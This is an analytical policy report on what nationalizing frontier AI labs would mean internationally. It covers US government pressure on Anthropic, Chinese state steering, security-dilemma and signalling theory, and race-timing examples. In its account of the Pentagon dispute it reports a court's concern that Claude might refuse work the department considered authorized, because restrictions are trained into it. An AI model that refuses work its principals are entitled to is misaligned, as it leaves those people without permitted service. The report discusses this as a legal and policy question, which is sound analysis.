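# International consequences of nationalizing frontier AI developers

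## What a state takeover of AI developers means

Nationalization is the transfer of a private company, or of the final say over its business, to a state. This report concerns the nationalization of frontier AI developers, the few companies and laboratories ("labs") that train the most capable general-purpose models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI in the United States and DeepSeek in China. As far as the public record shows, no state has nationalized one. But the idea has moved from speculative writing into draft bills and presidential interviews, mostly in the United States, as the newest models have become good at finding software flaws and as armed forces and intelligence agencies have started to use them. If the United States took over its developers, other governments, including those of China, Britain and Japan, would have to decide what the takeover meant and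 how to respond.

### Five decisions

The word "nationalization" suggests a change of owner. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that it obscures as much as it clarifies, and that the real issues are custody of the models, authority over their release, control of access and the last word in a dispute. With the choice of what to build and the money added, there are five decisions that a private lab makes today and that a state might take over:

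1. What to train: which models the lab builds, how much compute (chips, data centres and power) each one gets, and when a training run stops.
2. Who holds the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model, so custody settles who could copy it or quietly alter it.
3. When to release a finished model, and whether it goes on general sale, goes to a few chosen partners or stays inside the lab.
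4. Who may use it, in which countries and for what purposes.
5. Who receives the profits.

A state nationalizes an AI developer when it acquires either ownership of the company or final authority over what the company trains, releases and shares. If the company keeps its private owners and the state has power over only some of these decisions, the arrangement is partial state control. The border between the two is blurry. For example, reasonable people would disagree about whether a government had nationalized a developer if it could block any release but had no say over training.

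Ownership and control are easily separated. In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel without taking a board seat, which gave it a share of any profits but almost no say in the business. In mid-2026 the government, with no reported shareholding in Anthropic, directed a temporary restriction on access to the company's Fable 5 model because officials believed that someone had found a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic responded that the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions. U.S. Steel is an intermediate case, because the government holds a "golden share" that lets it veto some of the steelmaker's corporate decisions.

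### Why other governments look past legal title

A foreign ministry wants to know whether an AI developer's models will be used in cyber operations against its networks, whether its country's firms will still be able to buy access next year, and whom to contact when something goes wrong. The answers depend on who gives the developer orders and what they are likely to order, and have little to do with who owns its shares.

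In early June 2026, reports emerged that the US National Security Agency (NSA), which both attacks foreign networks and defends American ones, was using Anthropic's most capable model, Mythos, to help find vulnerabilities in Chinese networks. Anthropic was a private company at the time, but that would have done little to reassure the people who run those networks.

According to The Cairo Review, Anthropic has also placed engineers inside the NSA, and Chinese analysts treat this as proof that Washington will not let a company's values stand in the way of national security. American analysts often similarly describe China's private labs as nationalized in all but name. The article names no analysts on either side, so it is better evidence of how one close observer understands the two debates than of what either government believes. Still, one would expect this pattern if officials judge a lab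 by what it does for the state.

Foreign officials would learn something from a formal takeover even if the lab's daily work stayed the same, because a change of ownership is public and hard to undo, whereas a government can tighten or drop an informal understanding with a lab within days.

### How far the United States had gone by December 2026

The US government began by requiring the developers of powerful AI models to report their safety-test results and large computing clusters. President Biden imposed the requirement in a 2023 executive order under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct private industry for national defence. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

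In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that gives Congress non-binding advice, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or exceeds people at nearly all mental work. The Manhattan Project was the secret American project that built the atomic bomb. The commission wanted Congress to fund long-term contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies but, despite the comparison, did not call for the government to buy or seize them.

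The most serious clash between the government and a lab began in February 2026. Anthropic had put its Claude models into classified government systems but ruled out their use for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked the company to drop these limits, and it refused. In March the government declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two statutes, which allowed it to stop contractors from using the company's products. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that a federal court in California threw out one designation in August, partly because it found that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for speaking out. In late September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

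The second court's reasoning bears on how far the American state will tolerate a vendor's veto. The judges accepted that Anthropic might well have "noble intentions". But the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Claude would refuse work the department considered authorized, because Anthropic trains restrictions into the model and could in theory push updates to it. The legal test depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to the ruling as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that the administration urged the full court on 18 November to refuse.

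The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department, but other federal agencies may still buy it. It does not let the Pentagon make Anthropic train a version without the two limits, or take the weights. If the department had controlled Anthropic, it would not have needed to expel the company. Instead, it used a customer's right not to buy and put heavy pressure on other customers, while Anthropic went on deciding what to build.

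While that case was in the courts, the White House tried a softer approach. It withdrew a draft executive order on frontier models in late May 2026 and issued a slightly changed version in June. The order rejects requiring labs to obtain a licence or clearance before releasing a model. Instead, it sets up a voluntary 30-day channel for labs to let the government examine a model before release, with classified tests and protection for the company's secrets. The Cairo Review calls this "state access without formal state control". It is unclear how voluntary the channel is in practice. Several AI executives reportedly believe that officials now expect early access and steady consultation around every major launch, which would amount to an informal review, but these reports are second-hand.

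Trump began to talk about shareholdings in the same month. On 5 June he told reporters that a partnership between the public and the AI companies would be "a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, 2026). He named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026), which also describes a proposed public wealth fund to which OpenAI would donate shares. By July OpenAI had reportedly discussed giving the government 5% of the company (Abdullahi, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, 2026). When TIME asked Trump about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*, 1 October 2026). In late November he said it was "probably not too late" for the government to own a piece of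 Nvidia, which designs the chips that most labs depend on (Mint, *‘Maybe I should do it’*, 2026).

These remarks are harder to dismiss because the administration has been buying shares in so many other companies. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* counts 43 announced deals since the start of Trump's second term, which the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, estimates are worth around $30 billion. The government mostly bought shares in chip, mineral and quantum computing companies. None of the holdings that CBS News lists in *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* is in a frontier AI developer. A gift of 5% of OpenAI's shares would, on its own, affect only the fifth decision on the list above, the one about profits.

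After six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on safety controls in September, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". Its announced task includes outreach to consumers, religious organizations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force, which National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes as coordinating investigations and prosecutions that involve AI. Enforcing the law against people who misuse a model is ordinary government work, and the department's plan for the task force does not include running a lab.

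No takeover had occurred by early December 2026. The clearest sign is that private investors were still investing in the companies. OpenAI raised about $11 billion in early November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. So many buyers would probably not have paid such prices if they had expected the state to seize the companies.

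Those valuations also suggest why the US government, if it takes over AI developers at all, would probably control them without owning them. OpenAI's valuation is roughly forty times what the government has spent on all its stakes combined. Buying or seizing a developer would also raise constitutional questions about compensation and disputes over patents, liability and existing cloud contracts, while an order specifying who may use a model would cost the Treasury almost nothing.

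According to a Cairo Review article, the state will probably take control in stages. The first is visibility, through reports, tests and disclosure of large clusters. The second is conditional permission for some training runs and releases. The third, which the article calls operational integration, involves classified development work and secure government facilities for selected models. Outright seizure would become a serious option only if all this failed, or in a crisis. By that measure, the United States in late 2026 was well into the first stage and had improvised one second-stage measure, the Fable 5 restriction.

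The article lists four things that could push the process further: a model that crosses a widely recognized danger threshold, a big advance that officials learn about too late, military dependence on the models, and a shock from abroad such as a Chinese breakthrough. This is one analyst's forecast, and the stages could come in a different order. For example, the Pentagon was using Claude in classified systems before anyone had settled who could delay a model's release.

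In Congress, a draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization" among possible responses to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a federal AI department and a halt to advanced development until regulators have set safety requirements. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that he plans to revive his bill in January. His bill, which like Blackburn's is not law, would let the state veto what companies train. The companies would stay in private hands, but the government could break up any that broke the law.

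### State steering in China

China has much stronger means of directing its labs, which is partly why it has less need to seize them. The Cairo Review calls the Chinese approach "state steering". Officials require companies to file and register their models, review their cybersecurity and data handling, allocate compute, and act through Communist Party channels inside the business world. SASAC, the agency that supervises the central government's state-owned enterprises, presses them to build computing capacity and to join AI projects with private firms, which then rely on the state for infrastructure and orders. Beijing has a reason not to go further, because its labs depend on young engineers who can leave, on open research and on fierce competition between cities and firms. A lab that answered mainly to a ministry might fall behind even with privileged access to chips. According to the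 article, formal seizure is a last resort, for a firm that had become indispensable and would not take guidance, or for a war or a crisis over Taiwan. The article also finds no evidence that Chinese labs are deeply involved in military work, but outsiders can hardly check this because the Chinese military publishes so little. If the article is right, a foreign government that waited for a formal change of ownership could wait indefinitely while the Chinese state acquired most of the influence it wanted.

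### Three claims about the foreign response

Arguments about how other countries would respond to an American takeover mostly make three claims. The escalation claim is that rivals, especially China, would see the takeover as a bid for military advantage and race harder. The treaty claim is that governments that run their own developers could agree on limits to AI, and check that the other side was keeping them, more easily than governments that must first get private companies to comply. The alliance claim is that friendly countries would lose secure access to the best American models and the compute that runs them.

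These claims are compatible, although people sometimes treat them as alternatives. The escalation claim is about what Beijing would want to do, the treaty claim is about how hard an agreement would be to write and enforce once both sides wanted one, and the alliance claim is about what third countries could still buy.

Suppose that an office in Washington took over all five decisions at every American lab next spring. Chinese leaders might be alarmed and double the budget of their own programme. The office could promise to stop a training run and keep that promise, which no American official can do while several companies each decide for themselves. It could also cut off a Frankfurt bank's access to American models with a day's notice, perhaps because a deal with Beijing required it. Each claim would then be true because one authority had taken over choices that many companies used to make.

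The claims affect one another. If the race became bitter enough, neither side might want a treaty, even if one had become easy to draft. Allies who had lost access might build or buy their own models, and a treaty would have to cover every new developer outside American control. Much also depends on how many of the five decisions the state takes over. A 5% non-voting stake would give Beijing and Frankfurt little to react to, but a standing power to decide who may use each new model would affect both, even if the government never bought a share.

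## What a rival government would infer from a takeover

If the US government took over American AI developers, Chinese officials would see some of what had happened but would have to guess why. American leaders might want to stop the release of a dangerous model, keep spies away from the weights, build better weapons, or please voters who dislike technology companies. The motive matters because a government that wants safer models is a possible partner for China, but one that wants a decisive advantage, meaning a lead in AI large enough to overpower or coerce everyone else, is a mortal threat.

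### The security dilemma

The political scientist Robert Jervis explained in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain, for example, needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such navy could also raid Germany's coast and cut off its colonies, whatever the British intended.

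For Jervis, the severity of the dilemma depends mainly on two variables. One is whether offence has the advantage, meaning that it is easier to destroy the other side's forces and take its territory than to defend one's own. The other is whether outsiders can tell offensive weapons and policies from defensive ones. Together they give four possible situations:

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
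|---|---|---|
| Outsiders cannot tell offensive from defensive | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm as aggressors do, and striking first pays | The dilemma remains, but peaceful states can often all be secure at once |
| Outsiders can tell offensive from defensive | No dilemma, but aggression is possible; peaceful states can behave differently from aggressors and get warning of them | Doubly stable |

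Both of Jervis's variables apply to AI, though he was thinking of armies and missiles. Offensive and defensive AI programmes are very hard to tell apart. A model that finds flaws in software helps the owner to repair them and helps an intruder to get in, and the NSA does both kinds of work. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that nuclear technology occupies a narrow niche with infrastructure that outsiders can observe, whereas military and civilian AI are deeply integrated and often work identically.

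Whether AI favours offence is more disputed. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) argues that superintelligence might neutralize another country's nuclear deterrent, for example through superhuman cyberattacks. The political scientist James Fearon disagrees in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, arguing that a nuclear-armed defender can use decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver warheads. He adds that the attacker could never properly test its plan beforehand. If Fearon is right, China could survive a mistake about American intentions and so could wait for better evidence. But Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, even if they are wrong. A Chinese leader who thought the first superintelligence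 would disarm everyone else would put a takeover in the doubly dangerous box.

### Four motives and the acts that fit them

Governments often try to infer a rival's motives by looking for acts that a peaceful state would have no reason to take. Jervis gives the example of railways and ports, which alarm neighbours more when they have no commercial value. In January 1939 Mussolini told Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, that Hitler was arming for defence. Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for anyone to attack successfully, and asked why it wanted more weapons. A Chinese official might similarly ask why the US government needed to take control of labs that were already very strong and already worked for its armed forces.

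A government might have innocent reasons for taking over its AI developers. Competition might have kept the companies from stopping a dangerous training run, or they might have been unable to protect their weights from a foreign intelligence service. But a rival would struggle to identify the motive, because several motives would lead to much the same behaviour in the first few months. A government worried about accidents would hold back releases and test the models in private, while one worried about theft would move the weights to guarded sites and remove some foreign staff. A government building weapons would probably do all of these things.

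A rival government's best evidence of the motive for a takeover would be what happened to the labs' computing power. A takeover for safety should slow at least some training, while one for military advantage would more likely pool the labs' chips and speed up training. However, an outsider can see a data centre's buildings and power lines much more easily than it can tell what the chips inside are doing.

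A rival is most likely to underrate domestic politics as a motive. Trump has talked about giving the public a share in AI companies, and a president might take over a lab mainly for money or public approval. Chinese officials would have heard this explanation, but it is also the most reassuring one, and they would suffer badly if they believed it and were wrong.

An American administration that had nationalized the labs for safety could also err, by taking Chinese protests as a sign of guilt. When the Senate considered the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that it was aimed only at aggressors, and that a nation which complained should remember that "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." Jervis treats this as a failure of empathy. Acheson was so sure the other side knew his motives were peaceful that he took its alarm as a sign of guilt. Governments can also be too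 trusting, as Jervis thinks Britain was in the 1930s. Its leaders treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances, partly because of what they believed had caused the First World War. So it is not obvious that a Chinese government would be wise to give Washington the benefit of the doubt.

### Why assurances are not enough

If the US government announced that it had taken over the developers for safety, Beijing would probably learn very little. Fearon explains why in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). If a state could get a rival to moderate its behaviour by making a statement, and making it had no downside, it would do so whether or not the statement was true. A rival that understood this would ignore it. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was sincere, but German leaders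 expected Russia to bluster and largely disregarded it.

A costly signal is an act that is informative because a state with different intentions would find it too costly. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two kinds. A government can sink costs by incurring them up front, as when it mobilizes troops, or tie its hands by arranging to suffer later if it breaks its word, usually because voters or legislators would punish it. In a government takeover of AI labs, building a data centre to a more expensive design that foreigners could inspect would sink costs. A president who staked his reputation on a public promise not to use the labs for weapons would be tying his hands.

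Some evidence suggests that real politicians respond to such signals. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) reports a survey experiment in which both kinds of signal affected how members of the Israeli parliament judged a state's resolve, meaning its willingness to fight. A government that had just taken over its AI labs would want to prove nearly the opposite, which is likely to be harder. A state that is willing to fight loses relatively little by mobilizing, but a peaceful state that opens its laboratories to a rival gives away real secrets.

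Scholars disagree about how often peaceful states can convince others that they are peaceful. As Yoder and Haynes (2020) describe the debate, "offensive realists" hold that states must assume the worst about each other, while others think a peaceful state should always be able to find a signal that requires enough sacrifice to be convincing but not so much that it is reckless.

### A worked example

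Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the reasoning more precise. All the numbers that follow are invented. Suppose that before the takeover Chinese officials put the probability that the United States seeks a decisive advantage at 0.3. They think that a government with this aim would take over its labs with probability 0.6, and that one without it would do so with probability 0.2. After the takeover, they should believe:

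P(seeks advantage | takeover) = (0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.18 / 0.32 ≈ 0.56

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 governments that look alike from outside, 300 seek an advantage. Of those, 180 take over their labs, as do 140 of the other 700. So 180 of the 320 takeovers, or about 56%, are by governments that seek an advantage.

Suppose that the United States also offers to let foreign inspectors see what its labs are training. A government seeking an advantage would make this offer with probability 0.2, because inspectors might expose it, and a government with no such aim would make it with probability 0.6. In the imaginary group, the offer comes from 36 of the 180 that seek an advantage and 84 of the 140 that do not. The probability that the United States seeks an advantage is then 36 / 120, or 0.3. The takeover tripled the odds that it does and the offer divided them by three,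 so the Chinese officials return to their original estimate.

With the same numbers, if officials expected an offer of inspections and none came, 144 of the remaining 200 governments would be seeking an advantage, and the probability would rise to 0.72. The offer is strong evidence only because it is risky for a government with something to hide. If such a government could easily stage a harmless tour, and so made the offer with probability 0.5, the offer would lower the probability only from 0.56 to about 0.52.

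The example also shows why a formal takeover might matter less than one would expect. If the Chinese officials think the American labs already do what the government tells them, they would see a takeover as mostly a formality that a government might carry out for tax reasons or to settle a lawsuit. The two probabilities would then be close together, say 0.6 and 0.5, and the takeover would raise the officials' estimate only from 0.3 to 0.34. A rival who already felt nearly certain of the worst would not learn much either. With the original 0.6 and 0.2, someone who began at 0.9 would end at about 0.96.

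The arithmetic depends on numbers that no intelligence service could measure, and it reduces many possible aims to two. It also treats the takeover as a single event. Officials who were unconcerned by a change of owner might still be alarmed if Washington then merged the labs' compute into one project. The merger would change what the United States could do, even if those officials had long believed that the labs took government orders.

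### What each side already believes about the other's labs

So it is important to know how closely each government thinks the other's labs are tied to the state. The evidence is limited, and a commentator's guess is easy to mistake for an official position.

The commission that proposed a "Manhattan Project-like" programme in 2024 said openly that it wanted the United States to be "racing to and acquiring" AGI, as quoted in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. But there are reasons to doubt that this was a settled plan, and a Chinese analyst who read only the headline would have missed them. Martina and Tong (2024), in *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative*, noted that the commission stressed public-private partnerships and gave no specific investment strategy. Hyperdimensional's *Questions Unasked and Unanswered* found that the terms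 "AGI" and "Manhattan Project" seemed to appear nowhere else in the 800-page report, and its author suspected that the proposal was a trial balloon.

In one published Chinese response, the state-owned newspaper China Daily (2024) reported experts as saying that the document made Washington seem weak and defensive. The document also recommended ending China's normal trade status, so the experts' comment was not specifically about AI. The comment also doesn't show what Chinese leaders thought, because a state newspaper has reason to describe an adversary as weak even if officials are privately worried. This is again Fearon's problem of statements that are easy to make whether or not they are sincere.

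The main account of Chinese opinion on the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the reported work with the NSA is one observer's interpretation in The Cairo Review. He suggests that if Beijing assumes the American government and labs are closely intertwined, it will treat lab executives' statements as signs of the state's intentions. When the head of a lab compares AI to nuclear weapons, for example, Chinese readers may take this as the government describing a weapons project. He lists other facts that would support that assumption, including a former NSA director's seat on OpenAI's board. He also expects Beijing to see the Fable 5 restriction as further evidence that the labs belong to a national-security system, rather than as a dispute about safety.

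These facts are public, but the article gives no evidence that Chinese officials read them this way. The Anthropic dispute could support the opposite conclusion, because a company already an arm of the state would be unlikely to refuse the defence secretary, sue the government and win one of its two cases. Someone who takes the dispute as proof of fusion probably believed in fusion already, or is looking at the appeals court outcome and ignoring how long the company held out.

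American views of China are no better documented. According to SpaceNews, the commission's 2024 report attributed Chinese progress in critical sectors to state-led investment and "techno-nationalist" strategies. That is an official judgement, but it concerns Chinese industry in general and does not establish who gives orders at DeepSeek. Commissioner Mike Kuiken came closer to that question in an interview in Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). Asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, he said he would rather the US government had the capability, and added, "I'll take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week." He compared two governments, as though a Chinese company's AGI would naturally belong to Beijing. The Cairo Review's unnamed American analysts go further and treat the labs as already nationalized.

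If these beliefs are as common as The Cairo Review suggests, a formal takeover by either government would surprise its own citizens more than its rival. This is only mildly reassuring, because it reflects the suspicion each government already has of the other.

### Whether a takeover could stay secret

A government that feared a bad reaction might try to take control quietly, but secrecy can fail, as the case of the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov shows. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously. Early in 1942 Flyorov, then an air force lieutenant, went to a university library in Voronezh to see how Western physicists had responded. He found none of the responses he was looking for. The journals had almost stopped printing papers on fission, and the field's best-known scientists no longer seemed to be publishing. He concluded that the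 Americans were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

Flyorov was right. American physicists had begun to withhold fission papers in 1940, mainly to keep them from German scientists, and the absence of papers revealed the work they were trying to hide. The US Army did not set up the Manhattan Project until some months after he wrote his letter.

But people sometimes overstate what this case shows. Soviet spies in Britain had been reporting on the bomb since the autumn of 1941, so Flyorov's letter may not have influenced Stalin much. The case is also famous because Flyorov guessed correctly, and scientists who drew false conclusions from a gap in a journal would have left little record.

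Missing papers would be weaker evidence of a military project today than they were in 1940. University physicists then had no commercial reason to stop publishing, so military secrecy was the natural explanation, but AI companies routinely keep their methods from competitors. However, a rival can now watch much more than journals. AI Frontiers argues that a superintelligence project's energy use and the movements of well-known researchers would reveal it, and that even the wartime Manhattan Project leaked to foreign spies. Gossip in the labour market would also help a rival, as would millions of customers noticing that new models had stopped arriving. Anthropic now has public shareholders, who would expect to be told that the state had acquired their company.

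A full takeover would therefore be very hard to hide. A confidential instruction to train a particular model, or to delay one, would be much easier to hide, because the same people would work in the same buildings and use about as much electricity as before. If such an arrangement came to light, it would probably alarm Beijing more than an announced takeover, because a government preparing a surprise has a much stronger reason for secrecy than one worried about theft.

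### Making a takeover look defensive

An administration that wanted to reassure China would have to take steps that a government seeking an advantage would avoid. Several steps might qualify, but Chinese officials could find a reason to doubt each of them.

- It could invite foreign inspectors into its data centres. Beijing might suspect that the important work was happening elsewhere. Jervis adds that even perfect inspection cannot guarantee that a state will not become aggressive later, although it can give warning.
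- It could publicly halt its largest training runs for a year. This is a strong signal if others can check it, since a government seeking a lead would be giving up the thing it most wanted. But Chinese officials might think that the labs were waiting for new chips anyway.
- Congress could place the labs under a civilian department and forbid military use. Tying hands in this way works only if somebody notices a breach, and a secret military programme would have no audience. A later Congress could also repeal the law. *Quick on the Draw*, a study of how Americans read such signals, observes that Japan's neighbours have never entirely lost their suspicion of it, despite a pacifist constitution that severely restricts its use of force.
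- It could spend heavily on protecting the weights from theft. This would be expensive but would reveal almost nothing, because an aggressor wants protection too. Jervis remarks that criminals as well as policemen can use bulletproof vests. In 1936 the German foreign minister predicted that once Germany had fortified its western border, the countries of Central Europe would rethink their foreign policies, because France could no longer march in to help them.
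- It could keep selling its best models abroad and publishing safety tests. Foreigners would have no easy way to know whether a better model existed that the government had kept for itself.

Jervis suggests breaking a large bargain into small steps, so that each side can see whether the other has cooperated before it risks much. Washington might, for instance, share one set of test results and wait for a Chinese lab to do the same. But this is slow, and officials who expected the first superintelligence within a year might feel they had no time for it.

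Mueller's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues includes the bolder option of sharing some of the technology itself. If the United States offered China a version of Mythos restricted to repairing software, Beijing would struggle to explain the offer as part of a plan for domination. The Cairo Review calls any such proposal "politically radioactive" in Washington, even with careful conditions attached. Beijing would find the offer convincing largely because of that hostility, which also makes an American president unlikely to propose it.

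## Whether a takeover would speed up the race

A Chinese government that thought the worst of an American takeover might still not race harder because of it. It might lack the chips, or think that a faster race was too dangerous for China itself. The argument that a takeover would speed up the race needs four premises:

1. The takeover makes the American project faster, or makes it look faster.
2. China notices.
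3. China is able to speed up its own work.
4. China would rather speed up than hold back.

People use "racing" to mean both trying to finish sooner and cutting safety work to do so. The two often go together, but a country with a comfortable lead could work fast and still stop to test what it had built.

### Whether the American project would get faster

The main reason to expect a takeover to speed up development is that a government could pool the labs' compute. Three labs that each train a model on a third of the best chips repeat much of each other's work, whereas one project could use all the chips to train one model. But this gain comes from merging the labs, and a government could own all three and leave them competing.

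In *IV. The Project*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expects the labs to merge into it more or less voluntarily and without a formal purchase, perhaps through a joint venture with the government and the cloud companies. They would deal with the Pentagon much as Boeing does.

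Reorganizing the developers could easily take more time than pooling their resources would save. Aschenbrenner wants the core researchers vetted, constantly monitored and working in a secure government facility. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) warns that such measures might deter the best researchers. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2024) adds that a single project would probably be more bureaucratic and might produce fewer new ideas.

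Even Aschenbrenner expects the government to be "incredibly late and hamfisted". He points to early work on the atomic bomb, when the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for a grant of $6,000. Leo Szilard, who had urged the government to act, believed that officials had delayed the project by at least a year.

But Chinese officials would see the announcement of a merged project more clearly than its internal disorganization, and a cautious planner would assume that it was going well. So the merger would be more likely to make the project look faster than to speed it up.

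China would almost certainly notice a full takeover, but it might struggle to tell whether American progress had sped up. Outsiders currently judge that progress largely by testing the models that companies release. If the US government kept its best models to itself, Chinese officials would have to guess, and they could underestimate or overestimate American progress.

### How far behind China is

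Most estimates of the time gap put the best Chinese models four to nine months behind the best American ones. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14.

Government testers have reached similar figures but disagree about the trend. In the spring of 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind and said the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that CAISI probably has a political agenda and that an independent index showed a fairly steady gap. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, Britain's AI Security Institute found that the gap between closed frontier models and the best Chinese open-weight models, which anyone may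 download and run, had narrowed to four to seven months, from six to ten for most of 2025.

By late November the estimates had moved the other way. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* suggests that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. Washington had tightened the rules on Chinese firms renting chips in other Asian countries, and American labs had made their models harder to copy.

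Some sources say that the gap between American and Chinese models has almost closed. Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index called it "effectively closed", with Anthropic's top model only 2.7% ahead in March. In October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference at around 3%. These percentages are compatible with a gap of several months, because a small difference in score can take half a year to make up. The percentages compare scores at one moment, whereas a gap in months is the time since an American model first did as well as the best Chinese model does now.

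### What China could add

China does not seem to be making its greatest possible effort, so a takeover could still provoke it to go faster. Chinese officials have discouraged or delayed imports of Nvidia's H200 chips, apparently to help the domestic chipmaker Huawei, which a government that thought it was in a sprint would probably not do. China's talent and chips are also scattered. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American developers at the frontier against a changing group of dozens in China. Beijing might therefore gain more than Washington from pooling talent and chips, but it would also lose more competition.

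China could probably put up buildings and power lines quickly. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* says that in a decade China built roughly as much new electricity capacity as the United States has in total. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and that the fastest planned for a one-gigawatt site would take 12 months.

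Chips are a harder problem for China. Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that China could make good enough ones itself, at perhaps two or three times the American cost for the same performance, but he admitted that nobody knew how many. By late 2026, Zhipu AI, which develops the GLM models, had reportedly postponed releases because it could not get enough advanced chips. Beijing could move existing chips from chatbots to one large training run within weeks, but it could not build a chip industry that quickly. Mobilization would therefore probably help China more over three years than over six months.

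It is also unclear how much of this mobilization a takeover would cause. Aschenbrenner thinks China will mobilize anyway, once AI companies' revenues and the models' abilities make the stakes obvious. If he is right, a takeover might only lead China to mobilize sooner.

### A timing example

Suppose the leading American project needs 24 months to build some very powerful model and its Chinese rival needs 31. The American lead is then seven months, the same as Epoch AI's average. The other numbers are invented. Suppose also that pooling shortens the American project by four months, reorganization lengthens it by three, and China responds by mobilizing, which shortens its own project by five.

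| Situation | US finishes after | China finishes after | US lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No takeover | 24 months | 31 months | 7 months |
| Takeover, no Chinese response | 23 months | 31 months | 8 months |
| Takeover, and China mobilizes | 23 months | 26 months | 3 months |
| The same, but better American security denies China stolen work worth 4 months | 23 months | 30 months | 7 months |

If security does not improve, the United States loses more than half its lead in the takeover. If reorganization took seven months instead of three, China would finish a month ahead. With better security, the US lead returns to seven months, but China works much harder than before. A takeover could therefore intensify the race without changing the size of the US lead.

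So the example depends heavily on theft. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by the research organization RAND that keeping model weights from a determined state may be impossible without government help. However, a government can help or require a private company to guard its weights without taking it over. Companies can also strengthen their own defences. In October 2026 Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of someone else's. Several Chinese labs deny that they owe their progress to distillation, but Tom's Hardware treats the new defences as one reason the gap may grow. Only security that the labs could not have had without a takeover should count as a benefit of it.

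Hadshar and Davidson also expect China to try harder to steal from a single project, and perhaps to start earlier. A merged project has fewer security systems for a spy to break. But if it grew larger than the separate labs put together, it would have more employees to bribe and more buildings to break into. They conclude that theft would become harder but also more tempting, and that nobody knows which effect would be larger.

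### Whether a lead would buy caution

Aschenbrenner values a lead mainly because the leader can use some of it for safety. With a lead of only two months, the United States would have no margin and would rush through the most dangerous period. A two-year lead would let it delay a training run by six months to check that it could control its models, or move much of its compute to safety research. He thinks the country should offer China a deal once an American victory is certain, because Chinese leaders would then have little choice but to negotiate.

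Separate companies find it hard to use a national lead to slow down. A lab might be seven months ahead of China but only one month ahead of its closest American competitor. If it paused for two months, it would fall behind that competitor, although the country would still be well ahead of China. A single authority over all the American labs could delay development by five months and still keep a two-month lead. This is the best reason to think that a takeover could lead to more caution even if China sped up.

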